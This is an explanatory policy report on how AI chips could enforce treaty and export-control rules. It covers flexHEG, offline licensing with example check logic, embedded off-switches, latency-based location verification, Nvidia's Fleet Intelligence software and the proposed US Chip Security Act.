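# Which treaty and export-control rules AI chips could enforce, and what policy logic each rule needs

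## What must a chip know, remember and decide to enforce a rule?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in AI chips that report how an owner uses the chip, or block uses that a rule forbids. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes far more calculation than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so developers wire many chips into a cluster, a group networked closely enough to work on one task. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as a typical number for a leading developer. A workload is the computation that a chip or cluster is running, such as training a model or answering users.

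Regulators measure computing by total work and by speed. Work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers use total FLOP to measure the size of a training run. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Speed is measured by total processing performance (TPP). Under US export rules, a chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips.

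A chip's TPP is fixed by its design, so the maker can print it on a data sheet, but a FLOP total grows with use, so someone has to keep count. The chip in the example would need about 317 years at full speed to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, while 100,000 of them would need 28 hours, so no single chip's record would show that a large computation had taken place.

Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical, scarce and countable. But the law has mostly regulated them at the point of sale, after which regulators lose track of them. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that US export controls are based on the assumption that someone can verify the end use and end user after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

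### The flexHEG proposal

One response is to put the check on the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a general design for this, called flexHEG. In theory, software alone could prove some facts about a workload, using cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing else. But such proofs still require far too much computation for AI, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the think tank IFP.

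One of the design's three parts is a guarantee processor, a small trusted processor on or beside the AI chip that observes how the chip is used and applies the policy, which is the machine-readable form of a rule. (A set of policies is a ruleset.) In the fullest version, all of the chip's instructions and data pass through the guarantee processor. It can then block traffic, encrypt results so that only certain recipients can read them, and sign statements, called attestations, about what the chip has done. An attestation can disclose very little. For example, it might certify only that a model matching a given digital fingerprint took fewer than some number of FLOP to train.

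A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. The simpler kind is tamper-evident, meaning that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find later. The stronger kind is tamper-responsive, with sensors that trigger a mechanism to wipe the secret keys and permanently disable the chip. One such sensor is a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it.

The third part is the update process. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the authorised parties have signed them, say five governments out of seven. Time-limited licences, which are signed messages the chip needs to keep running, can force owners to install the updates. To prevent successive updates from steadily tightening control, Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners could always return to a permanent baseline ruleset, perhaps one that only limits cluster size.

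Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call the full system "a proposed technology". Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, describes it as a set of requirements whose feasibility depends on six smaller problems, not all of them solved. The 2024 paper reports work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the security requirements in full. The enclosure may be the weakest point. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though at an unknown cost per device.

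Petrie and Aarne also estimate that chips with the integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer begins active work. Adding the changes to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, which they call a rough estimate. The older generation would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, a figure they take from the research institute Epoch AI. This second stage would take longer if deployed computing power grew more slowly.

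Even a manufacturer that had started in April 2025, when the estimate was made, would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The source of that estimate aims for readiness by 2027, which is one reason it discusses faster routes at such length. A firmware update or a retrofitted network card might take two to four years if integration went smoothly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years after they left the frontier, with limited or no guarantees.

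### Measurement, state, decision, action

Any rule a chip could apply has four parts. The measurement is what the chip must observe, and the state is what it must remember between checks. The decision is the check itself. The action is what the chip does as a result: refuse to run, slow down or report.

A rule might let a chip perform at most $10^{21}$ operations, about twelve days' work for the chip in the earlier example, before its owner must seek new permission. The measurement is a count of operations, and the state is the running total, stored beside the limit. The decision is whether the total is below the limit, and the action is to stop when it is not. The comparison is easy, but protecting the running total is hard, and the rule has no effect if an owner can reset the total by cutting the power or restore an earlier copy of it.

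Petrie and Aarne list several sources of measurements: the contents of the accelerator's memory, the instructions sent to it, traffic between chips, built-in performance counters and power draw. An owner could falsify some of these more easily than others, and Petrie and Aarne suggest cross-checking several. A guarantee processor also needs a reliable clock for any rule that involves time.

Some facts do not appear in any of them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a licensing scheme for AI agents, requires the budget in a licence to use a unit that hardware can meter, such as FLOP, running time or the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). People off the chip decide whether anyone came to harm. The same limit applies well beyond that scheme. A chip can count operations, but it cannot detect who owns the company that rented it or what that company means to do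 with the model.

How strong the hardware must be depends on what the chip does to enforce the rule. If it only reports, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an owner who breaks it open risks discovery. If it must refuse future forbidden work, Petrie and Aarne call for a tamper-responsive one, since an owner willing to break the agreement openly could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and carry on. A chip could also slow work down rather than fully allow or refuse it, but fewer designs offer this. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for offering only on/off control and argues for continuous control.

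### How much logic the decision takes

Decisions differ in how much logic they need. In rising order:

1. Comparison with a stored value: the chip runs only while its clock shows a date earlier than the one in its memory.
2. Lookup in a signed list: the chip exchanges data only with chips whose identity numbers are on a list that a regulator has signed.
3. Counter with a limit: the chip adds up its own operations and stops at $10^{21}$.
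4. Fixed protocol among many chips: chips in a cluster send one another their counts along with the data, and all stop when the combined total reaches a cap.
5. Updatable program: the guarantee processor loads new checking code, written after the chip left the factory, for a rule that nobody had foreseen.
6. Learned classifier: a trained model examines power draw and network traffic and estimates whether the chip is training a model or answering users.

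The first four can work with fixed parameters, which are stored values, such as a date, a limit or a list, used by a check whose logic never changes. The fifth is programmable logic, a policy engine that accepts new code as well as new values. The classifier belongs at the top because new weights can change its decisions in ways that no one can tell from the numbers, although it could technically count as fixed, since its weights are stored values and its arithmetic never changes.

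The order reflects only how complex each rule's logic is. A simple comparison can still be hard to enforce if the quantity is hard to measure, and no program can supply a fact that the chip cannot observe.

More logic means a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and code that must work correctly for the rule to hold. Ansari describes a separate design by Petrie in which a block of about 40,000 transistors, on a chip with 80 billion, checks a signed licence. Ansari doubts that a block this small would have room for defences against electrical attacks. The flexHEG guarantee processor would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne would ideally like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Some of that size is for measurement, since the processor may have to verify arithmetic itself instead of relying on the accelerator's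 report.

Someone has to audit all of it, and under a treaty the auditors would include rivals of the country that made the chip. Petrie and Aarne argue for a separate guarantee processor partly because it can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its designers can publish its design without giving away trade secrets. Inspectors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Larger trusted systems have a discouraging record. Ansari lists a series of attacks on SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive code inside its processors, as a warning that such isolation is hard to make robust.

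Programmable logic also requires a chip's owner to trust whoever signs future code. Fixed logic, however, cannot be repaired. Petrie and Aarne concede that if their fallback, the baseline ruleset, is irrevocable and someone finds a security flaw in it, no one can patch the chips without the owners' cooperation.

The flexHEG reports favor flexibility. The ability to run general-purpose logic is the first property listed in the 2024 report and the first of the 25 goals in the 2025 one, because no one can predict which rules AI will eventually require. A footnote in the 2024 report adds that for ambitious uses the logic might itself be a large AI model, the top of the scale above. Yet the proposed update process already distinguishes replacing the whole system, which might need a supermajority of signatures, from altering a parameter file within a set range, which could need fewer. If most legal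 revisions needed only such parameter changes, general-purpose logic would be harder to justify as the first requirement.

### Five families of rule

Chips could help enforce five kinds of rule that treaties and export controls contain or might contain. Expiring licences come from export licences, which are legal permissions to ship chips abroad, and from treaty proposals under which a chip's permission to operate lapses unless the parties renew it. Location limits come from export controls, which treat buyers differently by country. Cluster-size limits have appeared in a US export-control consultation on restricting the links between chips, and in the reporting thresholds for large clusters in US Executive Order 14110, which the government revoked in January 2025. Training-compute caps come from domestic laws that attach duties to a FLOP threshold, such as the EU AI Act, and from treaty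 proposals that would make such a threshold a ceiling. Workload restrictions come from the end-use clauses of export controls and from proposals to ban particular training methods or kinds of data.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy (April 2026) covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It grades each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. It also rates how well each would serve domestic regulation, a bilateral agreement, a multilateral treaty with a verification body, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulation is the best served, since cloud providers already hold billing records and can cut off customers. The mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. On-chip FLOP metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG attestations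 and hardware off-switches all need research and development, and a scheme requiring several governments to jointly approve a training run is speculative.

Two of the mechanisms that Ansari puts at the core of treaty verification are further along. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments already restrict sales of chipmaking machines. So the gap is more in what the chip itself would do than in what a treaty could verify by any means. Ansari made the ratings alone from the published literature, without an expert panel, but took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

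Comparing a FLOP total with a cap takes almost no logic, and the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers metering based on these counters the cheapest design to deploy, but also the weakest against an owner determined to cheat.

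## What does a time-limited licence need?

The expiring licence needs the simplest check of the five kinds of rule. The chip runs while its licence lasts and stops if nobody renews it. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no live connection to whoever grants the licence, which its owner can deliver as a small file. The RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two US think tanks, set out the idea in January 2024, RAND in a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues and CNAS in *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. CNAS suggested that a regulator could use these licences to stop a chip whose owner had acquired it in breach of an export agreement, or one whose user refused a legally required check.

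An expiring licence lets a regulator withhold renewal even when it cannot send a chip an "off" signal. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that no one can reliably send such a signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

### How a chip checks a licence

CNAS and RAND gave broad overviews. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version that a firmware update could deliver to chips already sold (firmware is the low-level code built into a device). It works like this:

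1. The owner sends the issuer the chip's ID number, through a web portal or even by email.
2. If the issuer approves, it writes a short file and signs it with a private key. Anyone holding the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
3. When the chip starts up, or uses up its last licence, it looks for a new one in its storage. It checks the signature, the chip's ID, whether the licence is unused and whether the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example).
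4. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 3. Until it finds a valid licence, it refuses all computation and asks for one.

Petrie's example licence grants $10^{15}$ clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's internal timing signal. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence would last about 7.7 days.

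Every item in such a licence is a stored value or a counter:

| Item | Kind | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | Stored value | Matches the chip's own ID |
| Licence number | Counter that only rises | Higher than the last one used |
| Allowance of use | Counter that falls | Above zero |
| Expiry date (alternative to an allowance) | Stored value, read against a clock | Still in the future |
| Minimum firmware version | Stored value | Installed version is at least this high |
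| Issuers' public keys | Stored list | Signatures verify |
| Signatures required, *k* | Stored value | At least *k* are valid |

The whole check takes a few lines, in which "lock" means that the chip halts and asks for another licence:

```
when the chip starts, or its allowance reaches 0:
    L = next stored licence
    if valid_signatures(L, issuer_keys) < k:      lock
    if L.chip_id != chip_id:                      lock
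    if L.number <= last_number:                   lock
    if L.min_firmware > firmware_version:         lock
    if L.cycles < 1 or L.cycles > max_cycles:     lock
    last_number = L.number
    allowance = allowance + L.cycles

on every clock cycle:
    allowance = allowance - 1
```

If a licence had an expiry date, the chip would instead check its clock against that date at regular intervals. It would no longer need to keep a record of which licences it had used, because the owner would gain nothing by reloading an old one.

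Petrie's design stores the minimum firmware version on the chip instead of in the licence, using a ratchet that can rise but never fall. Owners therefore cannot reinstall old firmware that lacks the licence check. But a chip accepts any signed release above its current setting, so a flawed release stays usable on chips whose owners have not raised the ratchet past it. Putting a minimum version in each licence would block the flawed release at the next renewal, unless the flaw had disabled the licence check. It would also fit CNAS's proposal, in which a security module blocks the chip unless both firmware and licence are up to date. The version comparison is fixed, but the firmware it requires owners to install could contain any code.

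### Clock or counter

An issuer can limit a licence by date or by amount of use. Petrie chose to measure use in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. Chips also tend to have several internal clocks, so a mismatch between them could reveal tampering.

The choice between an expiry date and a meter that counts only working cycles matters most for chips that are not always busy. Suppose an issuer grants 90-day licences to a chip that works half the time. With an expiry date, the first licence lapses on day 90, after 45 days of work. With a meter, it lasts until day 180. If the issuer still sends a licence every 90 days, by day 360 the owner has received licences for 360 days of work and used 180. If the issuer then stopped renewing, the owner could run the chip at full load for another 180 days.

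Petrie suggests that regulators require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more. If the issuer waited until the meter reached zero, the owner could never hold more than 90 days of licensed work, but the chip would stand idle until the next licence arrived. A meter that ran whenever the chip had power would also narrow the gap between metered time and calendar time, but it would not count time the chip spent switched off.

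Power cuts create the opposite problem, because in Petrie's basic design the chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. An owner who restarts on day 10 of a 90-day licence forfeits 80 days. Shorter licences would limit the loss, but the chip needs permanent memory to record each one. The safest place is its eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and never restore. Petrie guesses that existing chips have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses allow a new licence about every 18 days over a five-year life, while 20 fuses allow one about every 91 days. Each restart in mid-licence burns an extra fuse, because the chip then needs a new licence.

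New hardware could preserve the meter's value through a power failure. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter that copies its value to permanent flash memory every hour. Copying more often would wear out the flash. A capacitor stores enough energy for one last copy when the power fails.

A clock avoids the stockpile but has to keep correct time while the chip is switched off, so it needs a battery inside the secure enclosure that lasts through shipping and storage. The clock also has to correct for temperature and pressure, and resist an owner who tries to slow it by changing either or interfering with the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could delete its keys if the sensors detect an anomaly.

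A counter replaces an expiry date with a quota of use. That may be enough to make stolen chips useless after a while, but a rule with a fixed end date, such as 31 December, needs a clock. For chips already in use, a counter is the realistic option.

Petrie also offers a method that needs no permanent memory. The chip generates a random number at each start-up, and the issuer signs a licence for that number alone. An old licence then fails because it was signed for an earlier number. The drawback is that the chip must exchange messages with the issuer every time it restarts.

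### Requiring several signatures

A thief who steals the issuer's private key can produce any number of licences. Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Under this *k*-of-*n* rule, the chip holds *n* public keys and accepts a licence if at least *k* of the matching private keys have signed it.

```
valid_signatures(L, issuer_keys):
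    count = 0
    for each key in issuer_keys:
        if L carries a valid signature for key:  count = count + 1
    return count
```

The loop goes through the keys, not the signatures, so a party that signs twice counts once. Compared with checking a single signature, the chip needs a longer list of keys, a count and a stored *k*, and it repeats the same signature test. Cryptographers can also split one private key among the parties so that any *k* of them can jointly produce an ordinary signature. The chip's check is then the same as for a single signature, but the chip cannot identify which parties signed.

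If a licence must be signed with two of three keys, one stolen key is not enough to forge a licence, and one lost key does not stop renewals. The chips would lock permanently if every copy of the keys were lost, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several locations.

### How long a licence should last

New rules reach a chip through its next licence, so a regulator who wants them in force quickly needs short licences. If renewals are spread evenly and each chip renews on the day its licence expires, the numbers for 100,000 chips with expiry dates work out as follows:

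| Licence length | Longest wait for a new rule | Average wait | Licences issued per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 36.5 million |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 5.2 million |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 1.2 million |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 406,000 |
| 365 days | 365 days | 6 months | 100,000 |

With a counter, the wait can be much longer. The half-idle chip in the earlier example could go up to 180 days before needing its second licence.

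Signing licences is a small part of the burden, since 36.5 million a year is a little over one a second. Operators would worry more about losing contact with the issuer. An owner who wants a week's protection against a broken connection must receive each licence a week early, which adds a week to the longest wait before a refusal to renew takes effect. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as emergency backups.

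The best licence length therefore depends on the rule. Ninety days would be adequate for a change in export policy that takes months to draft, but too long if a developer discovered that a common training method produced dangerous systems. O'Gara and colleagues do not settle the length or how an issuer would handle hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Embedded off-switches

A firmware check has a single point of failure, the test of the firmware's signature. In the usual attack, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the owner installs altered firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it tests the signature, so that the test wrongly passes.

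Petrie's off-switch design replaces that one check with thousands. Each "security block" is a circuit that generates its own random number, verifies its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The block also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100.

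A drawback of the design is that every block needs its own licence, so the issuer has to sign far more of them. With Petrie's figures of 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day, the issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. The chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. A fault in the blocks could also lock a chip whose owner has done nothing wrong.

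A block has no processor and runs no software, yet it performs the essential licence check, and most of its transistors verify the signature. A time-limited licence can therefore work with fixed parameters. Petrie also sketches a variant with no cryptography, in which each licence must reveal 50 secret bits that the block picks at random from 10,000.

The keys are harder to manage than the logic. Petrie's off-switch has the regulator's public key wired into the circuit, so if the matching private key leaked, the regulator could not replace the public key in chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. In the firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware, so an update can replace it. But this gives whoever holds the manufacturer's signing key as much power as the regulator, because they could release firmware that changes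 the regulator's key or removes the check.

Neither design is close to routine use. In 2024 Petrie thought that firmware licensing could reach chips within a year and that a more robust hardware version was two to four years away. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make its mechanisms secure enough. Two years later Ansari called enforcement built into hardware largely theoretical. But simpler forms of chip licensing are on sale. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

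### What the issuer has to know

The chip checks only that the issuer signed the licence. The issuer relies on the owner's application for facts such as who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for, and the application may be false. A smuggled chip would keep working as long as someone kept applying on its behalf. Petrie proposes random inspections. If inspectors find that chips are missing, the regulator stops renewing licences for those ID numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which also proposes licensing by firmware update, claims only that it would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not that it would achieve perfect security.

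The same check can serve very different policies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. An issuer could refuse licences for particular chips to stop smuggling, or for all chips to impose a complete halt. Petrie and Aarne suggest that renewal could also depend on whether auditors have seen evidence of how the owner used the chip. Even if that judgement were complicated, the chip would still receive only a signed file.

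Much therefore depends on the issuer. Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, since they might grant licences to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them, though they could distribute licences that a regulator had approved. Hardware cannot protect a chip's owner from an issuer that stops signing for bad reasons. Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three signatories could shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

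## What does a limit on location need?

A licence issuer mostly has to rely on the owner's report of where a chip is. A location check replaces part of that report with a measurement. Under export controls, a regulator mainly wants to know whether a chip is still in the country it was approved for.

Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres outdoors, but its signals rarely get through the walls of a data centre, and one group of researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Brass and Aarne compared the options and preferred timing messages. Other researchers had developed this technique to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data.

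### Timing a reply

The check relies on trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, and works like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and is not a recording.
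4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the message could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If the round trip takes $R$ milliseconds, the distance $D$ in kilometres is at most

$$D \le 200 \times \frac{R}{2} = 100R$$

A 1 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 100 km. Anything that slows the reply loosens the bound. If the chip took 1 ms to compute its signature, for example, the bound would grow by 100 km.

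Distance bounds from several landmarks narrow the area where a chip could be. Suppose two landmarks 150 km apart measure round trips of 1 ms and 0.8 ms. The chip is within 100 km of the first and 80 km of the second, so it must be where circles of those radii overlap, a lens-shaped area about 30 km wide and 100 km long. A third landmark off to the side would shrink this area further.

A short delay proves that a chip is near a landmark, but a long delay does not prove that it is far away, because the owner can always hold a reply back. Regulators therefore have to show that a chip is close to somewhere permitted, since timing it from Beijing cannot show that it is outside China. A rough location is often enough. Singapore is more than 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, so any reply that reaches a Singapore landmark within 19 ms over fibre must come from outside China.

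### Accuracy and cheating

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an IAPS example, a message from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich and Stockholm again, covering 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. The travel time of such a message gives a valid upper bound on distance, but the bound is too loose. Landmarks can correct for this by timing messages to one another over known distances to learn how slow ordinary traffic is.

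A dishonest owner could exploit the correction. If landmarks assumed that all traffic was as roundabout as the Moscow message, an owner 7,500 km away with a straight private fibre line would appear to be about 5,100 km away. Landmarks could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which no owner can beat, but the bounds would then be 50% larger, and IAPS thinks honest owners' chips might fail the check more than half the time.

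Published accuracy figures vary with the number of landmarks. An unsigned follow-up, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, collects several. Kohls and Diaz (2022) located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues (2024) did about as well in the United States using 450. IAPS cites a method with a median error under 10 km with excellent landmark coverage. None of these tests used AI chips. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that chips could be located to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took the figure from another outlet. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration of the technique on Nvidia's H100 but gives no accuracy figure.

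Single readings are unreliable, so the follow-up recommends sending about 20 pings per check and keeping the fastest. It also recommends waiting for a pattern of bad readings over hours or days before accusing an owner. If 1 percent of daily checks failed by accident, 100,000 chips would set off 1,000 false alarms a day. Requiring three failures in a row would cut that to one every ten days, provided the failures were independent, which they would not be during a long outage at one site.

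Theft of the chip's private key is a more serious problem than a private fibre line. An owner who extracted the key could run the chip in Shenzhen while a small computer in Singapore answered the pings. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

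### Three forms of the rule

A location limit can ask a chip to do very different amounts of work.

Under a reporting rule, the chip only signs replies, so it needs a key and a signing routine but no policy logic. Landmarks time the replies, a computer elsewhere compares the result with a map, and officials decide what to do.

Under a region lock, the chip will not run outside permitted territory. Printer makers similarly sell cartridges that work in only one part of the world. IAPS also suggests a milder version that slows the chip's links to other chips until the owner resolves doubts about its location. To enforce the lock on its own, the chip would need the landmarks' coordinates, a table for converting delays into distances, code to intersect circles, and a map of borders. That logic could stay fixed, but there is a lot of it, and the table would need regular updates as networks changed.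 It is simpler for the landmarks to work out the location and send the chip a signed pass, valid until a given date, confirming that it is in a permitted region. The chip then checks a time-limited licence, which is easy, as the previous section showed.

Under a proximity lock, the chip refuses to run unless it is close to an authorised server. It needs no map, because whoever chose the servers has already read it. The chip can do the timing itself:

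```
every check_interval:
    near = 0
    for each server in server_list:
        send the server a new random number
        wait for a reply, for at most server.max_delay
        if the reply is that number signed by the server:  near = near + 1
    if near < servers_needed:  lock

when a new list L arrives:
    if valid_signatures(L, issuer_keys) >= k and L.number > list_number:
        server_list = L.servers
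        list_number = L.number
```

The rule's settings are all values or lists:

| Item | Kind | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Server keys | Signed list | Which servers count |
| Maximum delay | Stored value for each server | How far from the server the chip may be |
| Permitted regions | Map or list of countries | Where officials place servers; the chip needs it only if it reads the map itself |
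| Check interval | Stored value | How long a chip can run after someone moves it |
| List number | Counter that only rises | Stops an owner from restoring an old list |

Having the chip time the server in a proximity lock also makes the chip's own key useless to a smuggler, because the server is the one proving its identity. The smuggler would need to steal the server's key or tamper with the chip's timer. For a 19 ms reply from Singapore to pass a 1 ms limit, the timer would have to run at one-nineteenth of its normal speed, which a comparison with the chip's other clocks would probably reveal. Altered firmware would defeat this check, as it would a licence check.

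A limit on location can therefore work with fixed parameters and a signed list, provided that trusted servers exist outside the chip. That condition is hard to meet because a key on the list identifies a server but does not reveal where it is, so someone has to make sure that the servers are not moved.

### Hard cases

When the list of permitted countries changes under a reporting rule, officials edit it on their own computers and the chips never receive it. With a proximity lock, the issuer signs a new list that adds servers in newly permitted countries and drops servers in countries no longer permitted. An owner who would lose by the change has reason not to install the new list, so the issuer has to tie it to the next licence or give the old list an expiry date. The checking code stays the same under either approach.

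**The site is near a border.** IAPS notes that Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a 1 ms limit from a Gdansk server would extend that far. A 0.3 ms limit would confine chips to 30 km, but more chips in permitted locations would fail the check. The follow-up suggests placing landmarks more densely, or adding an antenna for the authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites. An authorised server inside the data centre would work better, since a 0.2 ms limit would keep every chip within 20 km of it. Regulators would then need to verify the position of one server instead of thousands of chips, and inspectors could seal it in place.

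A landmark cannot time a chip that has no network connection. Under a reporting rule, a smuggler can keep a chip offline with no penalty except that its silence may look suspicious, and a lawful owner may also keep a data centre disconnected for good security reasons. Following up on that silence would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning. Under a lock, the chip stops working when its last successful check expires. A lawful disconnected site could satisfy a proximity lock with an authorised server on the premises, though someone would still have to bring in new lists by hand.

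**A chip in a lawful location can serve an unlawful remote user.** All three forms pass such a chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, notes that a server in Singapore might be running services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The follow-up excludes remote use from its scope. Changing the parameters would not detect it, because delay measures distance to the chip and remote users can be far from the chip.

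### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already sells chips that can sign statements about themselves, and its Fleet Intelligence software builds on that ability. The first version, in 2025, was optional. TechSpot described a dashboard that showed where a customer's chips were, while Converge Digest reported that Nvidia insisted the service had no kill switch, backdoor or hardware tracking.

According to Nvidia, the version now in general release runs a small program on the server that hosts the chips. The program reads data about the chips' condition and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, but cannot change any settings. Once a day, or on demand, the chips sign evidence of their firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares it with the expected values. This attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Older Hopper chips, including the H100, can only send data about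 their condition.

A signed statement of identity does not measure location. Nvidia describes grouping machines by the physical or cloud location they are enrolled in, which suggests that the customer supplies the location. It does not mention measuring how long machines take to reply. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communications latency, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location in audits. Nvidia has published no accuracy figure, so outsiders cannot judge whether the software would catch an owner who enrolled a chip in one country and ran it in another.

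On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Customers will be able to show the identity and location of their chips with it when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, audits them. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but no outside party has checked this count. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no start date or list of covered models, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties. The arrangement is a reporting rule, and Nvidia runs the service that receives the reports.

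### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal duty. The House version of the Chip Security Act dates from 15 May 2025, according to the official record in US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. A draft replacement text of July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows how loosely the drafters had come to define a "chip security mechanism". It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as:

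- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic certificates from a US-headquartered company that it still controls and can account for its chips
- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce finds can establish location "with significant confidence"

Commerce would have one year from enactment to require such mechanisms on advanced chips before export, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would spend the same year assessing stronger mechanisms, then have two more years to require any it judged appropriate. Export licence holders would have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was not at its stated location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and end user.

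The draft adds that the Act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would include a region lock) or location hardware on the chip. The Act sets a reporting rule, and because audits would satisfy the definition, the chip might not have to do anything.

Supporters mainly point to the scale of smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and says BIS lacks the staff to stop the smuggling. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argued in a committee release that China's AI capabilities depend heavily on American technology. The draft also offers exporters the prospect of quicker licensing for chips with stronger mechanisms.

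The chip industry objected on grounds of feasibility, cost and trust. In July 2025 two trade groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. Transformer also reports the worry that foreign buyers would distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Hoefer adds that honest firms would bear the costs while smugglers routed pings through proxies or disabled them. Proxies add delay, so they are a poor way to evade a timing check. Smugglers would do much better to disable the check, at least if the rule only requires reports.

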